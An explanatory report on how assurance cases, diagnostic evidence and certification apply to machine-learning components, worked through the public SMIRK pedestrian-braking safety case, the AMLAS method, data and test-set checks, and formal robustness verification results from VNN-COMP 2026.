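# Diagnostic evidence in assurance cases and certification of AI-enabled systems

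## What an assurance case is and who decides on it

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated context. An assurance case about safety is called a safety case. Developers of aircraft, railways, cars and medical equipment write such cases to persuade an authority to allow a system into use. The practice is more than fifty years old, according to Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) in *LLMs as Judges*. Machine learning makes the job harder because part of the system, the ML component, learns its behaviour from data instead of following a programmer's instructions. To make arguments about this component, developers rely on diagnostic evidence, meaning results that show how a model behaves or why.

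SMIRK, an emergency braking system that uses a camera to detect pedestrians, is a convenient example because its complete safety case is public. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes the system, which runs only in a driving simulator. When the radar picks up an object that the car will hit in under four seconds, the software passes the latest camera image to a neural network that looks for a pedestrian. If the network finds one, a second learned model checks whether the image resembles the training data, and a few hand-written rules reject impossible detections, such as a pedestrian in mid-air. The car brakes, at full power, only if the detection passes these checks.

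SMIRK's safety requirement is that the car shall brake if and only if it is about to hit a pedestrian. This requirement addresses two hazards. If the system misses a pedestrian, that person may die, although the driver can still brake. Ghost braking, where the system mistakes a traffic cone or an animal for a person, can also kill, and the driver has almost no chance to counteract it. An assessor therefore has to decide whether the evidence supports both parts of the requirement within the operating domain, which is the set of conditions where the function is meant to work. SMIRK's operating domain is very small: a single-lane country road in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

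### Reading a small case

A claim is a true-or-false statement about the system. Evidence is what the claim finally rests on, such as a test report or an inspection record, and the argument is the reasoning that connects them. Part of the SMIRK case, slightly simplified, goes like this:

- Top claim: the pedestrian recognition component satisfies the safety requirements placed on it, within the operating domain.
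  - Sub-claim 1: it identifies pedestrians whenever the radar gives less than four seconds to impact. Evidence: results of tests on images that played no part in training.
  - Sub-claim 2: it rejects false alarms caused by inputs unlike the training data. Evidence: the "safety cage", the part of the design that checks for such inputs.
  - Sub-claim 3: these two requirements correctly express the "if and only if" sentence. Evidence: the record of a formal inspection of the requirements document.

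Under the first sub-claim, the component may miss at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres. That limit would be high if the car relied on a single image, but the camera supplies ten a second. A further target requires that in 99% of five-image runs, the component misses a pedestrian in no more than one image.

The second sub-claim looks weaker, because including a mechanism for rejecting odd inputs does not establish that it works. The integration tests elsewhere in the case have to show that. The third sub-claim depends on who did the inspecting. All the reviewers worked in automotive research and development, but they came from the same organisations as the paper's authors.

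Engineers usually draw such arguments as diagrams. The most common notation is Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), developed at the University of York in the early 1990s. In the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), published by SCSC, a British club of safety engineers, a claim is a rectangle called a goal, and a reference to evidence is a circle called a solution. A parallelogram, called a strategy, describes the reasoning step between a goal and the goals beneath it. Context boxes define the scope, such as SMIRK's operating domain. An oval marked "A" holds an assumption, which the author deliberately leaves unsupported. One assumption in SMIRK's case is that the earlier hazard analysis set the right requirements for the component.

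The lines in a GSN diagram mean that the lower claims, if all true, are enough to establish the claim above them. A critic can therefore show that a lower claim is false, or accept them all and point to a possible failure they leave out. A specific objection of this kind is called a defeater. SCSC states explicitly that drawing an argument in GSN does not establish its truth. The diagram lets readers see the basis for the claim and challenge it.

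Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE) has fewer shapes and pays more attention to the kinds of step an argument may take. Bloomfield, Khlaaf and colleagues (2019), in *Disruptive Innovations and Disruptive Assurance*, list five, drawn from a study of real safety cases:

- Decomposition splits a claim into parts, as when SMIRK's developers divided "if and only if" into two requirements.
- Concretion makes a vague claim precise. "Identifies pedestrians" becomes "misses at most 7% within 50 metres".
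- Substitution replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about an equivalent thing, for example a simulated car for a real one.
- Calculation or proof derives a value.
- Evidence incorporation attaches a result directly to the claim it supports.

SMIRK's developers never take the substitution step, and they tell readers never to put the system in a real vehicle. Both notations express the same idea, which the international standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026 also adopts. In CSA Group's edition of the standard, the essential concept is stating claims and supporting them with argument and evidence.

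### Who tests, who argues and who approves

People in this field use several related terms loosely. The first five definitions below follow *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), a short guide from Dstl, the British government's defence laboratory.

| Term | Meaning | For the braking function | Who usually does it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | Checks one specific function, pass or fail | Does the car stop for an adult crossing 30 metres ahead? | Developer |
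| Evaluation | Combines many tests and trial use into an overall judgement | How well does it cope with crossings of every kind? | Developer or outside evaluator |
| Verification | Checks the system against its specification | Does it meet the 7% target? | Developer, preferably through a separate team |
| Validation | Checks the system against what its users need | Is it acceptable that the design covers only upright pedestrians? | Developer, with users and independent assessors |
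| Assurance | Builds a compelling case that the system is trustworthy | Does all the evidence together support the top claim? | Developer writes, independent assessor challenges |
| Certification | Decides that the system meets set requirements | May the maker sell cars with this function? | Authority or accredited body |

SMIRK could pass verification and still fail validation, since people sometimes sit or lie on country roads. The word "validation" causes confusion because machine learning engineers also use "validation data" to mean the examples on which they tune a model during development. Good results on those examples do not show that the system meets anybody's needs.

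The developer prepares the assurance case and reviews it first, independent assessors then examine it, and the certification body accepts or refuses it. According to Yu and colleagues, an acceptable case has no major flaws in the reasoning or weaknesses in the evidence. For the most critical algorithms, Dstl recommends that an independent team do the testing, on independent data. The names of these roles vary by industry. For example, UN Regulation 131, on emergency braking for heavy vehicles, separates the technical services that run the approval tests from the type approval authorities.

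Reviewers have a difficult job. They receive an assurance package, which contains the case and the test reports, data records and analyses behind it. The safety case for an air traffic control system can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 supporting documents, and its reviewers usually know the system less well than the people who built it. Yu and colleagues note that some reviewers respond by checking the presentation but not the argument. The evidence also depends on what the developer chose to look for. Dstl suggests that a team that has found no negative evidence probably has not looked hard enough.

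### Why the usual method fails for a learned model

For ordinary software, an assessor has firmer evidence than test results. *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) explains that aviation developers must trace each requirement to the code that carries it out, and each line of code back to a requirement that justifies it. Reviewers can then spot code that no requirement calls for. This gives them grounds to believe, without testing every possible input, that the software does what its designers intended and little else.

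A trained network breaks these links. In Vidot and colleagues' example, nobody can write down every way a runway may look in all weather and light, so developers collect images instead, perhaps millions of them, hoping that the images will complete the specification. The data then contain part of the requirement. SMIRK is a similar example on a small scale. Its network had trouble telling pedestrians from simple shapes until the developers added images of a cylinder to the training data, without writing any rule about cylinders. Adding 0.23% of the development images was enough.

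Engineers cannot trace the finished model back to the requirements either. It is a long arithmetic expression full of learned numbers, and they cannot point to the one that implements "children count as pedestrians". Developers therefore cannot use the code to rule out behaviour that training introduced by accident. They also learn less from a failed test than they would with ordinary software, because it may not be clear what to change.

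Conventional methods are still useful for the ordinary code in these systems, such as SMIRK's time-to-collision calculation and brake control, and the software that loads and runs a network. Bloomfield and colleagues analysed the source code of YOLO, a widely used family of image detectors that includes SMIRK's network, and found memory leaks and missing checks that could cause the program to load wrong but plausible weights, in which case even a perfectly trained model would fail.

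Vidot and colleagues, who work at Airbus and the University of Toulouse, expected no change to European aviation regulation for models that finish learning before installation. The regulation would still require the system to perform its intended function safely in all foreseeable conditions. The gap is in the industry standards for demonstrating this.

### Three kinds of diagnostic evidence

Dstl distinguishes confidence based on how a team developed a product from confidence based on examining the product itself. A good development process still supports confidence in a learned model, but because traceability is lost, assurance relies more on examining the product, and diagnostic evidence is the main way to do that.

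Test results come from running the model on inputs with known correct answers and counting the errors. Testers can check the model alone, to see whether it marked the pedestrian in the image, or run the whole system, to see whether the car stopped. Either way, the results directly support a claim about the inputs tested. Extending that claim to the road requires assuming that the test inputs resemble what the car will encounter and, if the tests ran in a simulator, that the simulator resembles the real world. Evidence against either assumption weakens the claim about the road, even if the test score is high.

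Explanations address why the model gave an output. For example, an attribution method scores how much each part of an image contributed to the output, which might indicate whether the network responded to a person or to the edge of the road behind them. In aviation, Vidot and colleagues identify four audiences with different needs: the designer, the authority, the pilot and the accident investigator. An explanation supports a claim about why the model gave an output only if it has fidelity, meaning that it accurately reflects what the model computes, and a persuasive picture can lack fidelity. Explanations are optional in practice, and SMIRK's developers argued their whole case without them.

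Monitoring records come from the system in use. A runtime monitor is a separate function that checks the model and intervenes when its output should not be relied on. In SMIRK, the safety cage does this by blocking the brake command and leaving control with the driver. Its log can support a claim that the car stays within its operating domain, provided that the monitor detects when the car leaves that domain. Each blocked command may have prevented either needless braking or braking for a real pedestrian, and the monitor alone cannot distinguish the two.

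### Prescribed objectives and argued cases

An authority can set the objectives itself and check that the maker meets them. The United States does this for pedestrian braking through Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 127, which requires the function on all new light vehicles and sets test scenarios. Cars must respond to a vehicle ahead at up to 90 mph and to a pedestrian at up to 45 mph, as Perez (2026) reports in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*. Every maker faces the same test, and a failure is hard to dispute. In preliminary government tests of 2025 models, current systems did not consistently avoid contact at high speed and in low light. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline from 2029 to 2031, according to its *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*.

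The weakness of this route is that somebody has to anticipate the right scenarios and specify them correctly. *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), a notice in the Federal Register, corrected an error in NHTSA's own scenario for a pedestrian who steps out from behind an obstruction. A pass also gives an assessor little information about situations the scenarios leave out. NHTSA is now asking for data on unexpected braking, which was the second of SMIRK's two hazards.

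In the other route, the maker states the claims and argues for them. Bloomfield and colleagues favour it for new technology, because validated standards do not yet exist and a claim can draw on whatever kind of evidence fits. This route requires more judgement, since the maker chooses the claims as well as the evidence, and two competent assessors may disagree about whether the result is sufficient. The documentation also grows quickly. AMLAS, a method for arguing about ML components, required 34 documents, data sets and other items even for SMIRK, which involved one pedestrian on an empty road.

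Most regimes require a manufacturer both to pass set tests and to satisfy an assessor about the system's design. UN Regulation 131 has one annex of pass/fail values and another of special requirements for the safety of complex electronic control systems. Regulation 152, UNECE's equivalent for cars and vans, also has an annex on electronic safety. In India, the Automotive Industry Standards Committee's *Approval of vehicles with regard to the Advanced Emergency Braking System (AEBS)* (2026) likewise combines a car-to-pedestrian track test with an assessment form for the electronics.

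## How evidence about a model enters the argument

SMIRK's developers built their safety case with AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method that researchers at the University of York published in 2021. AMLAS covers only the ML component, and is mainly for components that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before installation. Developers work through its six stages alongside ordinary development. In each stage they produce documents or data sets (artefacts), then fill in a template argument (a pattern) that connects the artefacts to a claim. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) sets out the current version, which the table follows.

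| Stage | Main inputs | Activity | Main artefacts | Claim they support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | System safety requirements; descriptions of the system, its environment and the component | Decide which safety requirements fall on the component | Requirements allocated to the component | The component satisfies these requirements in the stated environment |
| 2. Safety requirements | Allocated requirements | Turn them into measurable targets, then check the translation by expert review or simulation | ML safety requirements; validation results | The targets keep the intent of the allocated requirements |
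| 3. Data management | ML safety requirements | Specify, collect and check the data | Data requirements; three separate data sets; log of how the team made them | The data are good enough to develop and verify the model |
| 4. Model learning | ML safety requirements; development and internal test data | Train candidate models, test them and choose one | The model; development log; internal test results | The team developed the model adequately, and it meets its targets on internal test data |
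| 5. Model verification | The model; ML safety requirements; verification data | Test independently and, where feasible, prove properties mathematically | Verification results; justification of the verification data | The model meets each target |
| 6. Deployment | The model; descriptions of the system, environment and target hardware | Install the model, test again and plan monitoring | Log of deployment assumptions; integration test results | The safety requirements still hold in the finished system |

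Teams often go back a stage. A failed verification test, for example, may mean collecting more data or rewriting a requirement.

Like SMIRK's case, every AMLAS argument relies from Stage 1 onward on the assumption that the earlier hazard analysis, which AMLAS leaves to other methods, found the right requirements. Paterson and colleagues describe a system for diagnosing prostate cancer whose clinical use exposed a hazard that the designers had not listed. The system could classify a cancer correctly but mark too little of the tissue. A model can pass every test in Stages 4 and 5 while a hazard of this kind goes unnoticed.

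### From a hazard to a number

Paterson and colleagues use stop signs to show how a hazard becomes a measurable requirement. If a self-driving car misses a stop sign, it may enter a junction at speed. The engineers then reason as follows:

1. Decide how many missed signs per 1,000 miles are acceptable, for instance by comparison with a careful and competent human driver.
2. Divide by the number of stop signs the car will meet in 1,000 miles. This gives the acceptable probability of missing any one sign.
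3. Work out how many video frames the decision software needs in order to be confident that a sign is there.
4. Calculate from the car's top speed and worst-case braking how far away it must recognise the sign.

The resulting requirement is that the detector finds any stop sign on the car's path, in the correct location, in 95% of frames within 80 metres. Two more requirements cover needless stops, which can cause rear-end collisions, and signs that the detector puts in the wrong place. The example is only an illustration and gives no figures for the intermediate steps, so readers cannot check that those steps lead to 95%.

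In Stage 2 the engineers restate all three requirements as a single target, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This standard score for object detectors combines how many objects the model finds, how many of its detections are right and how well its boxes fit. The target must hold across listed levels of rain, fog, glare, darkness and damage to the sign. The risk of combining the hazards is that a model could miss more signs but raise fewer false alarms and keep the same score. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) warned against relying too heavily on one measure in the original guide, *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*. A reviewer should ask for evidence that a model scoring 0.90 also meets each of the three original requirements.

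SMIRK's developers avoided this problem by setting separate limits for missed pedestrians and false positives. But the accuracy limits are weakly justified, because the developers did not derive them from an acceptable number of accidents, as the first two steps above do. According to Borg and colleagues, the 93% accuracy target reuses a figure from an example in the AMLAS guide, and most of the other limits adapt earlier research on pedestrian detection. The developers did check the four-second trigger for braking against calculated stopping distances. Test results can show that SMIRK meets the limits, but the experts reviewing it in Stage 2 have to judge whether the limits are strict enough.

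### Whether the data fit the claim

Under AMLAS, a reviewer checks that the data are relevant to the operating domain, complete in covering its variations, accurately labelled, and balanced. Hawkins and colleagues illustrate balance with a DeepMind model for detecting acute kidney failure. The model's reported accuracy was very high, but 93.6% of the patients in its training data were men, so the result was weak evidence of its accuracy for women.

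SMIRK's data all come from a simulator. The developers sent eight human figures along the same 616 scripted routes, and ran another 100 scenarios with five simple shapes. They then divided the data by figure, so that no figure appears in more than one set:

- Development data: a casually dressed man, a woman in business casual clothes, a businessman and a cylinder.
- Internal test data, which the developers used to check their own model: a casually dressed woman, a man in business casual clothes, a sphere and a cone.
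- Verification data, for the independent test: a businesswoman, a child, a construction worker, a cube and a pyramid.

Splitting the images at random would have been easier, but it would have put almost identical images of the same figure in both the training and test sets, so a model could have scored well by memorising them.

The verification data must also stay hidden from the developers. Hawkins and colleagues explain that developers who see a failing image can add it to the training set and find a model that handles it, without fixing the general weakness behind the failure. Engineers from the company Infotiv, who had no part in developing SMIRK's model, led its verification. They belonged to the same research consortium as the developers, though, so they were less independent than an outside laboratory would be.

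A reviewer could also object that the test was too easy. Hawkins and colleagues recommend collecting verification data to try to break the model, including rare combinations of difficult conditions. The pedestrians in SMIRK's verification data walk the same routes as those in the training data, past scenery in which only the clouds move. The test therefore supports a claim about new people in familiar situations. Borg and colleagues also acknowledge that the model has seen very few things other than pedestrians, because nothing appears in the simulator unless somebody adds it.

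### From a test log to a claim

The Stage 5 pattern turns the assumptions behind a test result into separate claims, each with its own evidence. The test log shows only that the model met the requirement on the test data. The developers must also argue that the verification was independent, that the data were sufficient for the operating domain, and that the test platform resembled the real one.

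SMIRK's detector is YOLOv5s, a small network with about 7.5 million parameters. The team counted a detection as correct if the area shared by the predicted and true boxes was at least half of the total area they covered. The table gives the results on 139,526 internal test images and 208,884 verification images. The second learned model, the monitor, reconstructs the detected object from a compressed version and rejects the detection if the reconstruction is poor.

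| Requirement | Limit | Internal test, monitor on | Verification, monitor off | Verification, monitor on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found within 80 m | At least 93% | 95.9% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.31% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.012% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image runs with two or more misses | At most 1% | 0.24% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

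The component produces too many false positives on its own, but with the monitor it rejected every simple shape in both test sets. False positives here include real pedestrians around whom the model drew a poor box, so a false positive does not always mean ghost braking. All 13 false positives that remained within 80 metres in the internal test were of this kind, and braking for them would have been correct.

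With the monitor on, the component fails the independent test in the last row, because SMIRK's written requirement allows only 1% of these runs to fail. Borg and colleagues conclude that it passes because they compare the failures with a limit of 3%. A reviewer can find this discrepancy only by checking the number in the test report against the requirements document.

The monitor also caused just 20 extra misses in the internal test but 2,762 in the verification test, all within 50 metres. The construction worker, the only man in the verification data, accounts for 2,546 of them, presumably because nobody in the training data wears work clothes. Since every figure walks the same routes, he should appear in about a third of the roughly 87,000 pedestrian images taken within 50 metres. That puts his miss rate at nearly 9%, above the 7% limit that the component meets on average. Under another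 SMIRK requirement, the component must identify pedestrians regardless of their appearance. Borg and colleagues look more closely at children, whom they call the most troublesome group, and find that the component meets the limits for them.

The 9% figure may understate the danger to the worker. Once the monitor has rejected an object, SMIRK keeps treating it as an anomaly, whatever later images contain. One mistaken rejection can therefore prevent automatic braking for that person, despite the high frame rate.

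The component also performs poorly on pedestrians partly outside the camera's view, missing 22% of them in the verification data with the monitor on. The team recorded this in a log of known errors, along with the monitor's unreliability at close range. Because of that unreliability, they switched the monitor off for objects less than 10 metres away.

### The model that goes into the car

A reviewer also has to confirm that the model in the test report is the one in the product. This is fairly easy with SMIRK, because its model is public and readers can trace the evidence to individual changes recorded in the project's files. In commercial products, the model often changes after testing. Paterson and colleagues give the example of a car whose small onboard computer needs a lighter software library, which stores the model's learned numbers less precisely. The earlier test results then come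 from a slightly different model, so the team must repeat the verification on the car's own hardware.

Stage 6 tests the whole system. SMIRK's developers ran 25 of the 2,430 possible combinations of pedestrian, position, speed and angle, chosen so that every pair of conditions occurred at least once. Borg and colleagues report that the car started braking at the first opportunity in all 25 and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the other two, a pedestrian 20 metres away ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second, and the car hit the pedestrian at almost full speed. The developers counted this as a pass because the test only required the car to brake. The pass is fair evidence that the detector worked, but it does not support a claim that SMIRK prevents collisions.

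The car never braked for a shape in any of the 13 scenarios designed to provoke ghost braking. The developers repeated all 38 scenarios with small random changes and reported that the repeat runs passed too. They acknowledge as a weakness that every shape had the same simplified radar signature. More realistic signatures might have changed the results.

### Complete patterns and weak evidence

One objection to AMLAS is that developers can fill in its patterns mechanically. Paterson and colleagues accept that reusing an argument in the wrong setting can be dangerous, but respond that a pattern contains only the general reasoning. Each team must fill in the blanks with facts about its own system and, at certain points, justify its choices in writing. This helps only if the team thinks about what it writes. SMIRK's formal statement of the argument at each stage is little more than a list of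 artefacts. The verification statement lists the requirements, the data and the model but leaves out the test results, which appear only in the accompanying diagram and explanation.

A tidy argument can also hide weak evidence. SMIRK's diagram places a test report beneath the claim about the five-image requirement, and it looks the same whether the limit is 1% or 3%. Hawkins and colleagues try to guard against this by marking places in the diagram where developers must separately justify confidence in the data and the training process. Borg and colleagues publish their case so that others can scrutinise it. That is a good approach for a research project, and outsiders could not find the discrepancy without it. But most commercial cases are confidential, so the assessor may be the only outsider who can scrutinise them.

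Paterson and colleagues see the main weakness as the habit of asking whether the technology is safe instead of whether the whole system is. They recommend combining AMLAS with methods that cover the wider system. They also list open questions, including how to define precise safety metrics for a model and how to justify the four data properties on safety grounds. Teams have applied AMLAS to sepsis treatment, wildfire alerts and cars. These applications show that it can be used in quite different fields, but not that reviewers catch more faults with it than with another method. Paterson and colleagues are still running case studies of its effectiveness.

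### Systems that learn by trial and error or take instructions

The original AMLAS method assumes a fixed set of labelled examples. Reinforcement learning has no such set, because the model learns by acting, usually in a simulator, and receiving rewards. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts AMLAS to this case as AMLAS-RL. The main change is in Stage 3, where plans for training, internal testing and verification replace the three data sets. The developers are still not allowed to see the verification plan.

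Imrie and colleagues give the example of a simulated delivery vehicle that must reach its goal in at least 60% of missions, spend no more than 20 time steps in hazardous zones and hit an obstacle in at most 10% of missions. In 1,000 internal trials, it reached the goal 60.2% of the time, spent an average of 15.94 steps in the zones and collided in 7.56% of missions. The verification team got similar results from 500 random trials. They then ran 250 trials in which the vehicle started 20 to 30 centimetres from the obstacle. The success rate fell to 57.6% and the average time in the zones rose to 23.48 steps, so the vehicle failed two of its three requirements. Imrie and colleagues conclude that the team should return to Stage 3.

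Even the passing results are weaker evidence than they seem. The vehicle beat the 60% target by only two missions in 1,000, a margin well within chance. The 20-step limit applies to each mission, but the test result is an average, and many missions could have taken more than 20 steps even with an average below 16.

The verification team also built a simplified mathematical model of the vehicle and used software to check the requirements against it. As printed, the formula for reaching the goal in at least 60% of missions refers to collisions, because the numbers for two states are swapped. The reported results suggest a printing error. Still, a reviewer has to compare every formal property with the requirement it is meant to express, because the software will also check a formula that expresses the wrong requirement.

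Some newer driving systems also take instructions in ordinary language. Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, note that a passenger might tell such a car to reverse when somebody is behind it. They mention AMLAS-r, a version of AMLAS for arguing reliability, but consider existing methods unsuited to hazards that come from instructions. Their own method, RAISE, has one pattern for arguing that the car rejects dangerous instructions and another for arguing that it accepts safe ones, since a car that refused every instruction would never reach its destination.

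RAISE was tried on SimLingo, a driving system that runs in a simulator, using nine situations such as changing lanes, overtaking and reversing. The same instruction can be safe in one situation and dangerous in another, so the argument covers only the situations the analysts thought to list. In the final step, the analysts search the system's documentation for evidence to support each of the lowest-level claims, and they still have to judge whether that evidence is strong enough.

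## Testing the data and the trained model

Developers run several checks on the data and the model before they estimate how often the model will fail. Each check supports a much narrower claim than "the model works".

| Check | Claim it can support | Main assumption | What would overturn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of the operating domain | The data include every listed condition or combination | The list contains the conditions that affect the model | A failure in a condition that nobody listed |
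| Representativeness | Conditions occur in the data about as often as in use | The team knows the operational profile | Field records with a different mix |
| Separate test data | The model does about as well on new data of the same kind | The developers learned nothing from the test data | The same people or scenes in both sets |
| Natural disturbances | Performance holds up to a stated level of, say, noise | Artificial noise resembles real noise | Worse results on real recordings |
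| Adversarial search | This search found no small change that causes an error | The search was thorough | A stronger search that finds one |
| Formal proof | No input within a stated distance changes the output class | The verifier is correct, and the product computes the same function | A counterexample that works on the product |

### Covering the operating domain

Besides being complete, a data set should be representative, meaning that it contains conditions in the proportions the system will meet in use. The two aims conflict, because a model needs extra examples of rare conditions to learn them.

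Completeness is also difficult because conditions combine. Suppose the developers of a pedestrian detector list six conditions (light, weather, road surface, distance, clothing and walking direction) and give each four values. That makes 4⁶ = 4,096 combinations. Pairwise testing, which SMIRK's developers used for their 25 system tests, only requires each pair of values from different conditions to occur together in at least one test. Six conditions form 15 pairs, each with 16 combinations of values, which makes 240 value pairs to cover. Each test covers 15 of them, and about 20 well-chosen tests, less than 1% of the 4,096 combinations, cover them all.

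Suppose the detector misses people only when dusk, rain and dark clothes coincide. There are 1,280 three-way combinations, and 20 tests can include at most 400 of them, so the developers have less than a one-in-three chance of testing the one that causes the failure. They could cover every three-way combination with 64 tests, which is still a small number, but would leave at least three quarters of the four-way combinations untested.

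None of these plans shows how often the detector fails. The detector could pass a single test at dusk in rain by luck, and a plan that gives fog the same weight as clear weather does not match the operational profile.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned *MLEAP* (Machine Learning Application Approval), a two-year project that studied how developers could measure completeness and representativeness. Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis tested methods on three aviation tasks: transcribing air traffic controllers' speech, finding damage in images of aircraft, and helping drones avoid collisions. The project published its final report in May 2024.

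The team identified more than fifteen factors that affect completeness and representativeness. No method they tested could isolate even a few of these factors, and the experiments on speech data gave no helpful results. The underlying problem is that measuring these properties objectively requires knowing the full extent and distribution of what the system will encounter. The team recommends using the description of the operating domain to decide what data to collect, then using the trained model's behaviour to find gaps. An assessor should therefore treat the claim that the data are representative as an expert judgement, which measurements can inform but not replace.

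### Whether good results carry over

The NASA report *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024) describes generalisation in terms of the gap between a model's performance in use and its performance on the training data. Nobody can measure performance on every future input, so developers use test data as a stand-in. The test data must be independent of the training data and come from the same distribution.

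Test data is no longer independent if information from it influences the model, a problem called leakage. SMIRK's developers guarded against this by keeping each figure in a single data set, but leakage also occurs when developers try many models and keep the one with the best test score.

Developers need both a typical test set, to meet the requirement for a matching distribution, and a difficult one, to follow the AMLAS advice to collect verification data that might break the model. They should report the results separately, because difficult data reveal weaknesses but the average score on them does not estimate performance in use.

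Mathematicians have tried to limit the gap by theorem. In the simplest version, if training chooses among M possible models using n independent examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ the gap is at most

√((ln M + ln(2/δ)) / 2n).

The formula is useful when M is small. But if each of the 7.5 million parameters in SMIRK's detector takes up 32 bits, M is 2 to the power of 240 million. The developers would then need more than 80 million independent images to rule out even a gap of 100 percentage points with the formula. The MLEAP team tested more refined bounds and found them precise for moderately sized networks but inconclusive for deep ones, so for most image models the claim of generalisation depends on the test data.

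An average over those data can hide a dangerous group of cases. The target for MLEAP's aircraft inspection task was 95% accuracy, and EASA's contractors ask how the 5% of errors are distributed. Suppose a test set contains 950 dents and 50 lightning strikes. A model that finds every dent but misses every lightning strike scores 95%, the same as a model that misses 5% of each. On a smaller scale, SMIRK's average hid the high miss rate for the construction worker. Developers should therefore set limits for important subgroups before testing. If they search many subgroups afterwards, some will look bad by chance, especially the small ones.

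A test score alone does not show why a model does badly. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes three sources of error: the chosen type of model may be unable to represent the task, the training examples may be a poor sample, or the training procedure may have settled on a poor solution. Collecting more data mainly helps with a poor sample, so a team that does this after every failed test may be fixing the wrong problem.

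### Disturbances and adversarial search

Agogino and colleagues call a model robust if it keeps its intended behaviour when its input varies within set bounds. The output of a robust model can still rightly change, because every classifier has boundaries between classes, and fog can become so thick that no pedestrian is visible. Testers therefore have to choose disturbances that leave the correct answer unchanged.

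MLEAP's speech system had a target of getting at most 10% of words wrong, regardless of background noise, accent or speaking speed. Engineers can test such a requirement by adding noise in steps and recording where the error rate passes 10%. The result supports a claim about that kind of noise up to that level. They should also test combinations, because a strong accent on a noisy radio may cause more errors than either would alone.

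An adversarial search looks for the worst small change to an image instead of a typical one. In projected gradient descent, a standard method, the software calculates how to alter each pixel to make the correct answer less likely. It changes all the pixels slightly, trims any change that exceeds a set limit, and repeats. A single altered image that the model gets wrong disproves the claim that the model is robust around the original image, although a camera might never produce the altered one.

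Failing to find a counterexample is weak evidence that none exists. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of 60 problems, some with counterexamples that the designers had made difficult to find using projected gradient descent. A deliberately simple tool that relies on this method found no counterexamples, while the competition's overall winner, α,β-CROWN, found 45.

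### What a robustness proof establishes

Formal verification can rule out counterexamples altogether within a small region. If a network assigns input x to class c, a local robustness proof establishes that:

every input x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for all i also receives class c.

Here i indexes the input values, such as the colour values of pixels, and ε is the most that any of them may change. If ε is 1/255, each colour value can change by at most one step on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

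Most leading verifiers work roughly as follows:

1. Replace each input value with the range of values it could take.
2. Carry these ranges through the network layer by layer to obtain limits on the outputs.
3. If the score for class c is certain to stay above all the others, the proof is complete.
4. If the limits are too loose to decide, split the problem into cases and repeat.

Simple range calculations give loose limits because they ignore how values depend on each other. If x lies between 0 and 1, such a calculation puts x − x anywhere between −1 and 1, although the answer is always 0. Splitting into cases reduces this problem, but the number of cases can grow very quickly. A run ends with a proof, a counterexample or no answer in the time allowed, and a reviewer should not count a run with no answer as a pass.

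A proof covers only a small region around one chosen input, so 10,000 proofs cover 10,000 small regions of the operating domain. Fog or a turned body changes many pixels by far more than ε, so the new image falls outside the region. The proof also does not show that class c is correct. If a network mistakes a construction worker for background, the proof may only show that it makes the same mistake throughout the region. Finally, many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, which can change the answer in borderline cases.

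### How large a network verifiers can handle

In the annual VNN-COMP competition, the organisers run each team's verifier on the same problems, with time limits. The table shows the 2026 winner's results on some of the benchmarks.

| Networks | Parameters in each | Problems | Proved | Counterexample found | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, collision avoidance for drones | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
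| VGG-16, image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Traffic sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. The winner solved every problem on VGG-16 but only 61.5% of those on transformers about 2,000 times smaller. Transformers contain more complicated operations, but the comparison is not entirely fair because some VGG-16 problems allowed changes to only a single pixel, and the VGG-16 time limit averaged 20 minutes, compared with 100 seconds for the transformers. The transformer benchmark also excluded the easiest cases.

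Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, but the designers had removed most of the images with counterexamples, so a faulty tool that always returned "proved" could also have scored 100%. ACT returned ten incorrect results elsewhere in the competition.

Verifiers can check properties of the ACAS Xu networks over whole ranges of inputs, instead of around single examples, because each network receives only five numbers describing the positions and movements of two aircraft. This approach is impractical for camera images because they have thousands of inputs. The competition also included a simplified relative of SMIRK's detector that works on images of 52 × 52 pixels, and the winner solved 66 of 72 problems. That test required at least one box to keep identifying the object, but it did not require the box to be in the right place, which SMIRK also needs.

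Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but these networks are less accurate. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, ordinary networks classify well over 90% correctly. Ladner and colleagues report that a network trained to resist changes of up to 8/255 classified 57% of the images correctly, and the verifier could prove robustness for only 35%.

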